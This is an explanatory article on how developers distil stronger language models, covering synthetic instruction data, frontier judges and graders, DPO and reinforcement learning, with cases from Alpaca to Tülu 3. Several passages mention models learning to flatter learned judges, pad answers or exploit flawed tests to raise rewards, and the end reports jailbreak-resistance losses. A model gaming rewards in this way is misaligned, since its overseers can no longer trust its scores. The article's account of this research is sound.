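# How rival developers train on frontier model outputs: synthetic data, graders, reward signals and test sets

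## What a stronger model can supply to another model's training

Distillation means training one machine-learning model on the output of another. Developers call the model that produces the output the teacher and the model trained on it the student. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the teacher is usually the stronger of the two. It is often a frontier model, one of the strongest available at the time. Its owner usually keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) private and sells access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model and receive text back. A follower is a developer that uses another developer's stronger model to improve its own.

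The most familiar method is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) also lists the stronger model's reasoning and its "judgments about which answers are better and why" as things the weaker model can learn from. A frontier model can also write practice problems for another model, write the programs that check its work, and help its developers choose between two versions of it. How much a rival developer gains from any of these depends on the stage of training at which it is used.

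### How developers train a model after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, commonly in three stages.

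Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. It raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt usually serves only as context, so the model learns to write the response and not the question. SFT is good at teaching form, such as the layout of an answer or how to call a tool. Verma argues that it also limits how good the model can get, since a perfect imitator is only as good as its demonstrator. A follower therefore has a reason to want a strong demonstrator.

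Preference training consumes pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, the developer trains a second model to predict them, and that second model then scores the first one's output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. Its raw material, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it in a study of how to detect training data, is a set of triplets: a prompt q, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Training increases the quantity

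log [π(y⁺|q) / π₀(y⁺|q)] − log [π(y⁻|q) / π₀(y⁻|q)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a response and π₀ the probability that it gave before this stage began. The preferred response has to gain more, relative to the starting point, than the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own attempts. Something scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward. Where a program can check the result, by matching a number against the known answer or running tests on a piece of code, developers call that program a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, define the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

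v(x, y) = α if the response is correct, 0 otherwise

with α set to 10, and subtract a penalty as the model drifts away from its starting point.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used RL algorithm, has the model make several attempts at one question and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below, so the update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, usually after dividing the differences by the spread of the scores. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Verma had this problem with a model meant to use a search engine. Its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way, and the reward stayed flat until a short round of SFT on a few hundred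 well-formed examples produced some attempts that passed.

The stages differ widely in how much prepared material they use. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts for SFT, 354,192 preference pairs, and only 29,946 prompts with verifiers. The last number is small because RL reuses prompts for new attempts; in some of their experiments the model made roughly 100,000 attempts at 7,473 school mathematics problems. Olmo 3, a later open model, used more SFT data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs for the model's instruction-following version. Post-training still took far less computing time than pretraining, about nine days compared with about 47 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). A follower that starts from somebody else's free base model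 can skip pretraining, and much of what it still lacks is good examples, labels, tasks and scores.

### One coding question, five uses

Suppose a rival developer wants its model to write better programs and chooses the task of writing a Python function that merges overlapping time intervals in a list. Given 1–3, 2–6 and 8–10, the function should return 1–6 and 8–10.

The frontier model can answer a training question itself, for example by writing a requested function. The follower stores the answer, with any explanation, as an example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which its own model learns to reproduce the frontier model's text token by token. It needs the frontier model only once per question and can reuse the stored text as often as it likes, including to train later models. Lambert and colleagues built part of their coding data this way, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 35,000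 Python problems and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the programs that solved them. For a longer job, such as repairing a fault in a large codebase, the stored example is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final outcome. Many models also write out a reasoning trace before they answer, but providers commonly hide it (OpenAI uses the term "protected reasoning"), so the follower often gets the answer without the reasoning that led to it.

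A verdict asks for much less text. The follower's model writes two versions of the function, one of which sorts the intervals first while the other assumes that they arrive in order and fails when they don't. A frontier model in the role of judge, that is, a language model that compares or scores responses, reads both and replies with perhaps a single letter. The follower now has a preference pair for DPO. It needs the judge once per pair, though pairs go stale as the model changes, and a follower may come back with fresh ones after each round of training. Its model never trains on the judge's words. It trains on the two functions, both of which it wrote itself. (Some followers put a frontier model's answer into the pair as well, and then its text does get in.)

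During reinforcement learning the follower needs a score for every attempt. Tests can check whether a function merges intervals correctly, but they are little help in judging whether the code is readable or the explanation accurate. The follower can have a frontier model judge these qualities using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria: five points for handling unsorted input, three for a correct explanation, two for clear names. A judge whose score serves as a reward is called a grader. The follower needs the grader at every training step because the model writes new attempts at each one. With 64 questions per step and eight attempts at each, that is 512 gradings a step, and more than half a million over a thousand steps. The follower's model receives only the score, not any text from the grader. A follower can spend less by collecting a set of frontier scores and training its own scoring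 model on them, but that model will get some scores wrong. The frontier grader is fallible too. Verma warns that models can learn to flatter learned judges or pad their answers, which raises the score without improving the work.

The frontier model can also write a new task, such as coding a function that merges bookings from several calendars, along with a dozen tests that cover cases such as an empty list and one booking that ends the minute another starts. Those tests are a verifier, and together with the task and a place to run the code they form an RL environment. The follower needs the frontier model only to create the task, and can then check millions of attempts on its own machines. The follower's model reads the task, which the frontier model wrote, but it trains on its own attempts and normally never sees the tests. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation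 attacks* (2026), such training calls for tens of thousands of distinct tasks.

A test is easy to reuse because it doesn't change, but this also means its mistakes persist. For example, if every test lists its bookings in order, a function that fails on unsorted input earns full reward at every training step. Verma describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy on exact answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

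Finally, a frontier model can help the follower choose between versions of its own model, perhaps from before and after a change in the data. The follower puts the interval question and a few hundred others to both versions. The frontier model compares the answers pair by pair, and the follower keeps the version that wins more often. Repeating this, and keeping each change that raises the chosen score, is called hill-climbing. The follower needs the frontier model for each comparison, which may happen once a week or every hundred training steps. The results are not used in the training calculation and affect the follower's model only through the developers' choices. Developers can make some of these choices without a frontier model. Lambert and colleagues tested their smaller model every 100 steps of RL and picked the final version using mathematics and instruction-following scores that a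 program can compute. Their wider set of development tests also included AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a model judge prefers one system's answers to another's.

### Whose model, and with whose permission

All five uses are technically the same whoever owns the stronger model. Companies routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate in the same post in which it accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside a company or under a permissive open licence. Licensed distillation has become ordinary. For example, the SFT mixture in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, includes datasets generated by models with downloadable weights, among them DeepSeek-R1,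 Qwen3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of using output this way on an industrial scale. A good deal of other work falls between licensed and forbidden use. Its developers, including Lambert and colleagues, published it openly and named the proprietary models they used, but this does not settle whether the provider's terms allowed a later developer to train on the data.

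The cases in the following sections come from universities and research institutes as well as American and Chinese companies, and the categories overlap. For example, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes an openly described academic project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The project selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

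### Leverage and restriction

Two questions run through all of these cases: how much each use gives a follower, and how hard it is to restrict.

Leverage is how much a follower's model improves per frontier output, or per dollar spent on such outputs. If 1,000 worked answers raise the share of coding problems that a model solves from 30 to 40 per cent, the leverage is one percentage point per hundred answers. The uses of frontier outputs can rank differently on the two measures. A verdict may be one letter long, but the judge must first read two whole answers, and providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Leverage also depends on whether an output can be reused. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was making one expensive query do repeated work, which describes a stored answer or a set of tests much better than a grade, because a grade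 applies to a single attempt.

Any figure for leverage also needs a baseline. Some of the gain from 1,000 frontier answers would have come from 1,000 answers by a weaker, free model, and only the difference is due to the frontier model. One should not expect the rate to hold as the number of examples grows, either. The few hundred examples that got Verma's search model started made all its later reinforcement learning possible, and there is no reason to think the next few hundred would have done as much.

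Restricting these uses is difficult because a student, a working programmer and a rival developer can all send the interval question in identical words. The Frontier Model Forum says that each method it lists, including grading and synthetic data, also has benign uses, and that this makes detection hard. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI looks for customers who score responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Many legitimate businesses also score responses and generate large amounts of synthetic data.

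The effect of closing a follower's account depends on when the provider does it. A follower that has already stored the frontier model's answers and tests keeps them. But if a follower relies on a frontier grader and loses access during a training run, the run has no reward until the follower finds a substitute. Hiding the model's reasoning does little to prevent its use as a grader, because a grader returns almost no text. Grading can also be hard to spot, since comparing two versions of a model may take only a few hundred requests, which look much like those of any company testing its own product.

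## Alpaca and the instruction datasets written by proprietary chatbots

Having a stronger model write the examples for supervised fine-tuning became popular in March 2023, when a group at Stanford University released a model called Alpaca. The group used 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters that Meta had recently made available to researchers. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the data and the training together cost less than $600.

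### Building Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had developed the method a few months earlier in *Self-Instruct*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its own training data without a stronger model.

Self-Instruct began with 175 handwritten seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, the researchers showed GPT-3 eight existing ones, six written by people and two that it had produced earlier, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote any input the task needed, such as a sentence to correct, followed by an output. For classification tasks, they had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an input to match, because when it wrote the input first, most of the inputs had the same label. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none.

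To keep the collection varied, Wang and colleagues added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. All six words of "Write a poem about the sea" appear in order in the seven words of "Write a short poem about the sea", so the score is 2 × 6 / (6 + 7), or about 0.92, and the filter drops the second instruction. "Write a letter to the council" shares only three words with the first, scores 0.5 and stays. The filter compares only wording, so "Compose some verses on the ocean" would stay too.

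The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct. Before training on this material, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop. It scored 6.8 on 119 unfamiliar tasks, measured by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers on a scale of 100. Training raised its score to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained with human annotations. A model can therefore learn a good deal about following instructions from its own flawed text, so not all of Alpaca's improvement over LLaMA should be credited to OpenAI's model.

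Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seeds and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a stronger model that already followed instructions. According to their README, they also wrote a new prompt that spelled out the requirements for an instruction, and they requested 20 instructions at once, which made the data much cheaper. The generation script in the tatsu-lab repository still uses ROUGE to catch near-duplicates. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or about one cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

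Five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is only weak evidence that the two models were equally good, because there were few judges and the prompts covered everyday tasks such as emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually good enough. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

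### From Alpaca to Vicuna, WizardLM and Orca

A model had written nearly all of Alpaca's questions, but later that month a team from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi used questions from real users. For LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for around $300. The conversations were long and had several turns, so the team raised the maximum length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. The team did not have to query OpenAI's models for any of this training data, because ChatGPT's users had already done so.

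The Vicuna team used GPT-4 to judge the model. Vicuna scored a total of 638 over 80 questions, 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. This result led to the widely repeated claim that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics or code.

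*WizardLM* (2023) describes using ChatGPT to make Alpaca's instructions harder. Its developers argued that people mostly write easy instructions because difficult ones take expertise and effort. They had ChatGPT rewrite instructions in ways such as adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. A request for a function that merges time intervals might become a request for one that also leaves the original list unchanged. Each rewrite could add only 10 to 20 words, so the difficulty rose gradually. Another prompt asked for an entirely new and rarer task in the same field. The developers discarded failed rewrites, including those to which ChatGPT gave a short reply containing "sorry". Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000 and took 624,000 requests to ChatGPT.

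They then trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these examples, the same number as Vicuna had, to produce WizardLM. Ten annotators preferred WizardLM to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, by 12.4 percentage points on WizardLM's own test set and 3.8 on Vicuna's. ChatGPT had written the answers in both datasets, so the difference probably came mostly from the questions. A rival developer can get more from each frontier model answer by asking better questions, although the rewriting and checking took about two and a half requests for every example in the full set. ChatGPT still beat WizardLM overall, by 40.8 per cent to 28.0. WizardLM did better on the hardest questions, but those were only part of a 218-question test set.

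Microsoft trained Orca, published in June 2023, on millions of responses in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 explained how they had reached their conclusions, so that the smaller model could learn from the steps as well as the result.

### Gudibande and colleagues' test of imitation

The scores for Alpaca and Vicuna suggested that developers could train a model close to ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training imitators from three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

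Their main dataset, a broad mixture of ChatGPT's output, combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, some 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They gathered it all without using OpenAI's API. For comparison, they built a narrow dataset aimed at Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. Starting from ten question-and-answer pairs, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones.

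About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated around 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but kept improving with larger base models. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Benchmarks with known answers gave a different result. The broad mixture failed to improve accuracy on general knowledge, coding or factual questions, and sometimes reduced it. On Natural Questions the scores were:

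| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT output | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, eleven points more than the larger LLaMA model. Training that model on 6,000 narrow examples closed seven points of the gap, while training it on a dataset more than ten times as large widened the gap by five. Some of this may be due to answer format. The benchmark gives credit only for answers that match the reference exactly, which favors a model trained to give short answers over one trained to answer in paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues also thought that the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks explained the losses.

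"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" measured style to find out what the crowd workers had been responding to. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13 per cent of the time, the imitator trained on the most data 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 per cent for LLaMA to 98 per cent for that imitator. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss this. The imitators did pick up one useful habit, ChatGPT's reluctance to produce toxic text.

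Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning helps it use them. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. The same month, Meta's LIMA experiment, which used only 1,000 fine-tuning examples, supported a similar view.

### What later reasoning data changed

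The study's broadest claim, that imitation does little for problem solving, has not held up. The best-known counterexample is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, then fine-tuning several smaller models on its output. The smaller models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. By 2025 this kind of fine-tuning had become standard practice. According to the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers now start with filtered reasoning from existing models and get strong behaviour from supervised fine-tuning alone, before any reinforcement learning.

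The training examples had changed more than the method. ShareGPT's conversations mostly contained finished answers, and a model can imitate the tone of such answers without learning how to reach them. A reasoning trace includes the intermediate steps, and developers can discard traces that end in a wrong answer, as the OpenThoughts project later did on a large scale. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it could see all of the reasoning.

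Other parts of the study still hold. It had already shown, using 6,000 factual questions, that imitation works much better when the data concentrates on one kind of task, and reasoning datasets concentrate on mathematics and code. Its emphasis on base models also looks sound. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on worked examples. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Such a gain would be hard to explain if the base model had not already contained much of what was needed. Results from reasoning data also have not refuted the findings that copying a chatbot's manner adds little factual knowledge, or that human raters can mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

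Gudibande and colleagues also noted that they had tested only supervised fine-tuning. They said their conclusions might change if a proprietary model were used to improve another model in other ways, for example by supplying the preferences for reinforcement learning.

### How published datasets spread frontier outputs

Taori and colleagues paid OpenAI once for the model outputs in Alpaca's dataset, then published them online. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, pointed readers to the 52,000 examples, a 21.7-megabyte file that anyone could open on GitHub. People can download such a file without an OpenAI account or any requests to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot monitor their use or cut off their access. The group included a warning about OpenAI's terms of use with the release, but this could not prevent copying. They soon took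 down Alpaca's public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the data was already in use elsewhere, and WizardLM's developers built their own dataset from it.

When another developer trains on Alpaca's file, the original queries influence one more model at no extra cost. That developer may not know which model wrote the text. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), a survey and dataset from a Polish language-model project, reviews what the makers of open-weight models disclose about their instruction data. The French company Mistral described the data for its first 7-billion-parameter model only as instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. Google trained its first Gemma models partly on answers from a teacher model that it did not name.

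Most open datasets now descend from other datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares post-training data, describes the usual methods as rewriting or combining existing examples and distilling stronger models, and describes data made from scratch as scarce. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets, then of the datasets they came from, and found 971 links among 430 datasets. The number of new general-purpose datasets with no identifiable ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. Choosing the first 83 by downloads, likes and citations favours older datasets, which may explain part of the drop.

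Developers can easily include the same source twice without noticing. In the open-instruct-v1 dataset, 46 per cent of the examples were exact duplicates, because the Self-Instruct data had come in by more than one route. Test questions spread in the same way. One collection of 1.3 million examples contained 38 per cent of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because the collection's developers had included other datasets that contained them, though they never added the benchmark itself. Li and colleagues could trace only what developers had documented, so there are probably more links than they found, including undeclared use of proprietary models.

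Recent projects often use teachers with downloadable weights. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) uses OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as its main teacher, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as alternatives. *OpenResearcher* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to generate trajectories of an agent doing research with a web browser. These projects and Rufus-Air are only examples, but they show that a developer no longer needs a proprietary API to get long reasoning traces or agent trajectories. According to *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, DeepSeek generated instruction data for DeepSeek-V3 with its own models, such as V2.5 and R1.

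Li and colleagues observe that developers often keep the same instructions through several rounds of reuse while replacing the answers. A dataset whose answers all come from gpt-oss-120b may therefore still contain questions that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, and a developer who checks only the latest teacher's licence will not find them.

### Chatbot text in web crawls

Frontier outputs also reach other developers through pretraining, without anyone making a dataset of them. People post chatbot answers on websites, and developers collect those pages as training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such text has become in a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The pages date from January 2019 to August 2026. Detectors mistake some human writing for AI writing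 and miss some AI writing, so the paper estimates both error rates and corrects for them.

An estimated 24 per cent or so of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It was highest, at 27.5 per cent, on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. It was 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most central domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

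These figures do not measure how much one developer gains from another. The estimate combines text from all language models, including open-weight ones, and counts pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. Developers also filter web pages heavily before training, so the share in the final data could be quite different. Most of this text is presumably ordinary web copy, which would teach a model much less than worked solutions to hard problems.

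In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and says that it did not add them on purpose. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the inclusion was unintentional, since an answer copied from a public web page looks the same as one bought through the API. OpenAI also cannot prevent this kind of transfer by closing accounts, because its own customers posted the answers, and most of them had no interest in training a model.

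## UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Tülu 3: a frontier model's verdicts as preference data

Gudibande and colleagues had left open whether a proprietary model might be more useful for judging answers than for writing them. By October 2023, two groups had tried using one as a judge. A group based mainly at Tsinghua University had GPT-4 score about a quarter of a million responses and published the scores. A group at Hugging Face then used those scores to train a small chatbot called Zephyr.

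### How GPT-4 scored the responses

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including ShareGPT's conversations and the harder instructions that WizardLM's developers had made. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4, and had each write a response. The pool included weak and strong members of the same model families. Without that mix, one family's style might have consistently received high scores, and a model trained on the data could have learned the style instead of the quality.

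GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of each score and showed it all four responses together, to keep its standards consistent. They also had it explain each score and, in a separate request, critique each response. The critiques averaged 143 tokens.

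If four versions of a function have average scores of 4.5, 3.75, 3 and 2.25, any two of them make a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Cui and colleagues counted 340,025 such pairs in the whole dataset. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to predict the scores. On four datasets of human preferences, its scores matched people's choices 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anyone could then score new responses with this free model instead of GPT-4.

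### What one label changes

DPO trains a model on such pairs by minimizing the loss

L = −log σ(β × m)

Here DPO trains the model to increase m. This is the rise since training began in log π(y⁺), the log probability that the model gives to the preferred response, minus the rise in log π(y⁻), the log probability that it gives to the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes the loss as a simple cross-entropy loss, the kind used to train ordinary classifiers.

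Take again the two versions of the interval-merging function, with the correct one as y⁺ and the one that fails on unsorted input as y⁻. With natural logarithms and β = 0.1, training might change the numbers as follows:

| | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After many updates | −39 | −45 | 8 | 0.371 |

Before training, the model was about seven times as likely to write the faulty version as the correct one (e² ≈ 7.4). Afterwards it is about 400 times as likely to write the correct one (e⁶ ≈ 403). If the judge had preferred the faulty version, the loss would also have started at 0.693, but this change would have raised it to 1.171. Training would instead have made the faulty version even more likely. The judge's label therefore sets only the direction of the change. The rest of the calculation uses the two responses and the model's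 own probabilities.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Final values of −44 and −50 would also give 0.371, although the model would have become less likely to write either version.

### Zephyr's gains

For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then labelled the response with the highest average score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. They didn't need to collect labels from GPT-4 because Cui and colleagues had already published them. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

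*Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* compares several ways of using the UltraFeedback data and tests the resulting models on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dialogues | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| The same, then SFT on the top-scoring responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
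| The same dialogues, then DPO on the pairs | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| DPO on the pairs without any SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |

The model got worse when trained to imitate the top-scoring responses, but improved when trained to prefer them to others. This suggests that the gain came from the comparison rather than the text of the good responses. The gain was modest, and on AlpacaEval it was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.2 points. The final model, trained with three passes over the pairs instead of one, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. Zephyr was still much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

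GPT-4 

supplied the labels and also scored both tests. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards long answers, so part of the gain may reflect these biases.

### Tülu 3 and a model's own responses

For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used the same approach on a larger scale. They started with 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score responses from their own fine-tuned model and from strong open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

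Labelling a model's own responses matters because making a bad response less likely helps only if the model might otherwise write it. If another model's function fails because of a mistake the follower's model never makes, a label against that function changes little. Labelling functions that the follower's model wrote itself corrects mistakes it does make, and makes it more likely to write the good functions it can already produce.

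To keep such labels fresh, a developer has to query the judge repeatedly, which starts to resemble reinforcement learning with a frontier grader. By contrast, any developer can use a published set like UltraFeedback, but most of the mistakes in it come from models other than the one being trained.

### Preference pairs without a judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether Tülu 3 had needed GPT-4o's verdicts. They kept its prompts and its fine-tuned starting model, but used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B to write every preferred response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, without comparing the responses. They estimated that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, which this method saves. Generating the preferred responses took about 6 per cent of the original computation.

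| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's data, with GPT-4o's labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, so the trained model scored about six points higher than the model whose responses it had learned to prefer. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the difference in quality, or delta, within each pair. They illustrated this with a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer. SFT on answers with three bold sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in bold, because the model had learned to write more bold sections but not how many.

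They also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The closer the arrow points to the true direction, the more accurate the classifier. Preference training on labels from two teachers moves the student, on average, in the direction

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where θ_c is the better teacher's arrow, θ_r is the worse one's, and dividing by the length makes each arrow one unit long. The better teacher points closer to the truth, so the difference points partly towards it, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own. For a student that is right 80 per cent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, at least 90 per cent of teacher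 pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. This result assumes that the teachers' errors are random. Language models learn from many of the same web pages and probably share some mistakes, so the proof shows how the method can work without guaranteeing that it will.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Lambert and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model on data that included responses by GPT-4o, so Geng and colleagues removed the frontier model from only one stage of training. Alibaba's small models are also an imperfect substitute, because the company does not publish all their training data and frontier outputs may have shaped them too.

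The 0.4-point lead should count as a tie. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, then five random seeds, and reported the best run. They compared it with the released Tülu 3 model, which Lambert and colleagues had also picked from several seeds. Geng and colleagues did rerun the tests on the Tülu 3 model with current code, which slightly raised its scores.

A second experiment better isolates the judge's effect. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the two small Qwen models, and it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5 per cent of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's response was simply assumed to be better, so the frontier judge did not improve the average for these responses. The method also worked on an Olmo 2 model, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original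 preference data.

The averages leave out safety, where the results were mixed. The starting model scored 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Training on Tülu 3's preference data lowered this score to 79.1. Two of the three small-model datasets lowered it less, to 89.2 and 82.0, but the one with the best benchmark average lowered it to 74.7. That dataset's preferred responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, so training on those pairs probably made the model easier to jailbreak too. A judge that checked for safety could have reversed the preference in some of those pairs.

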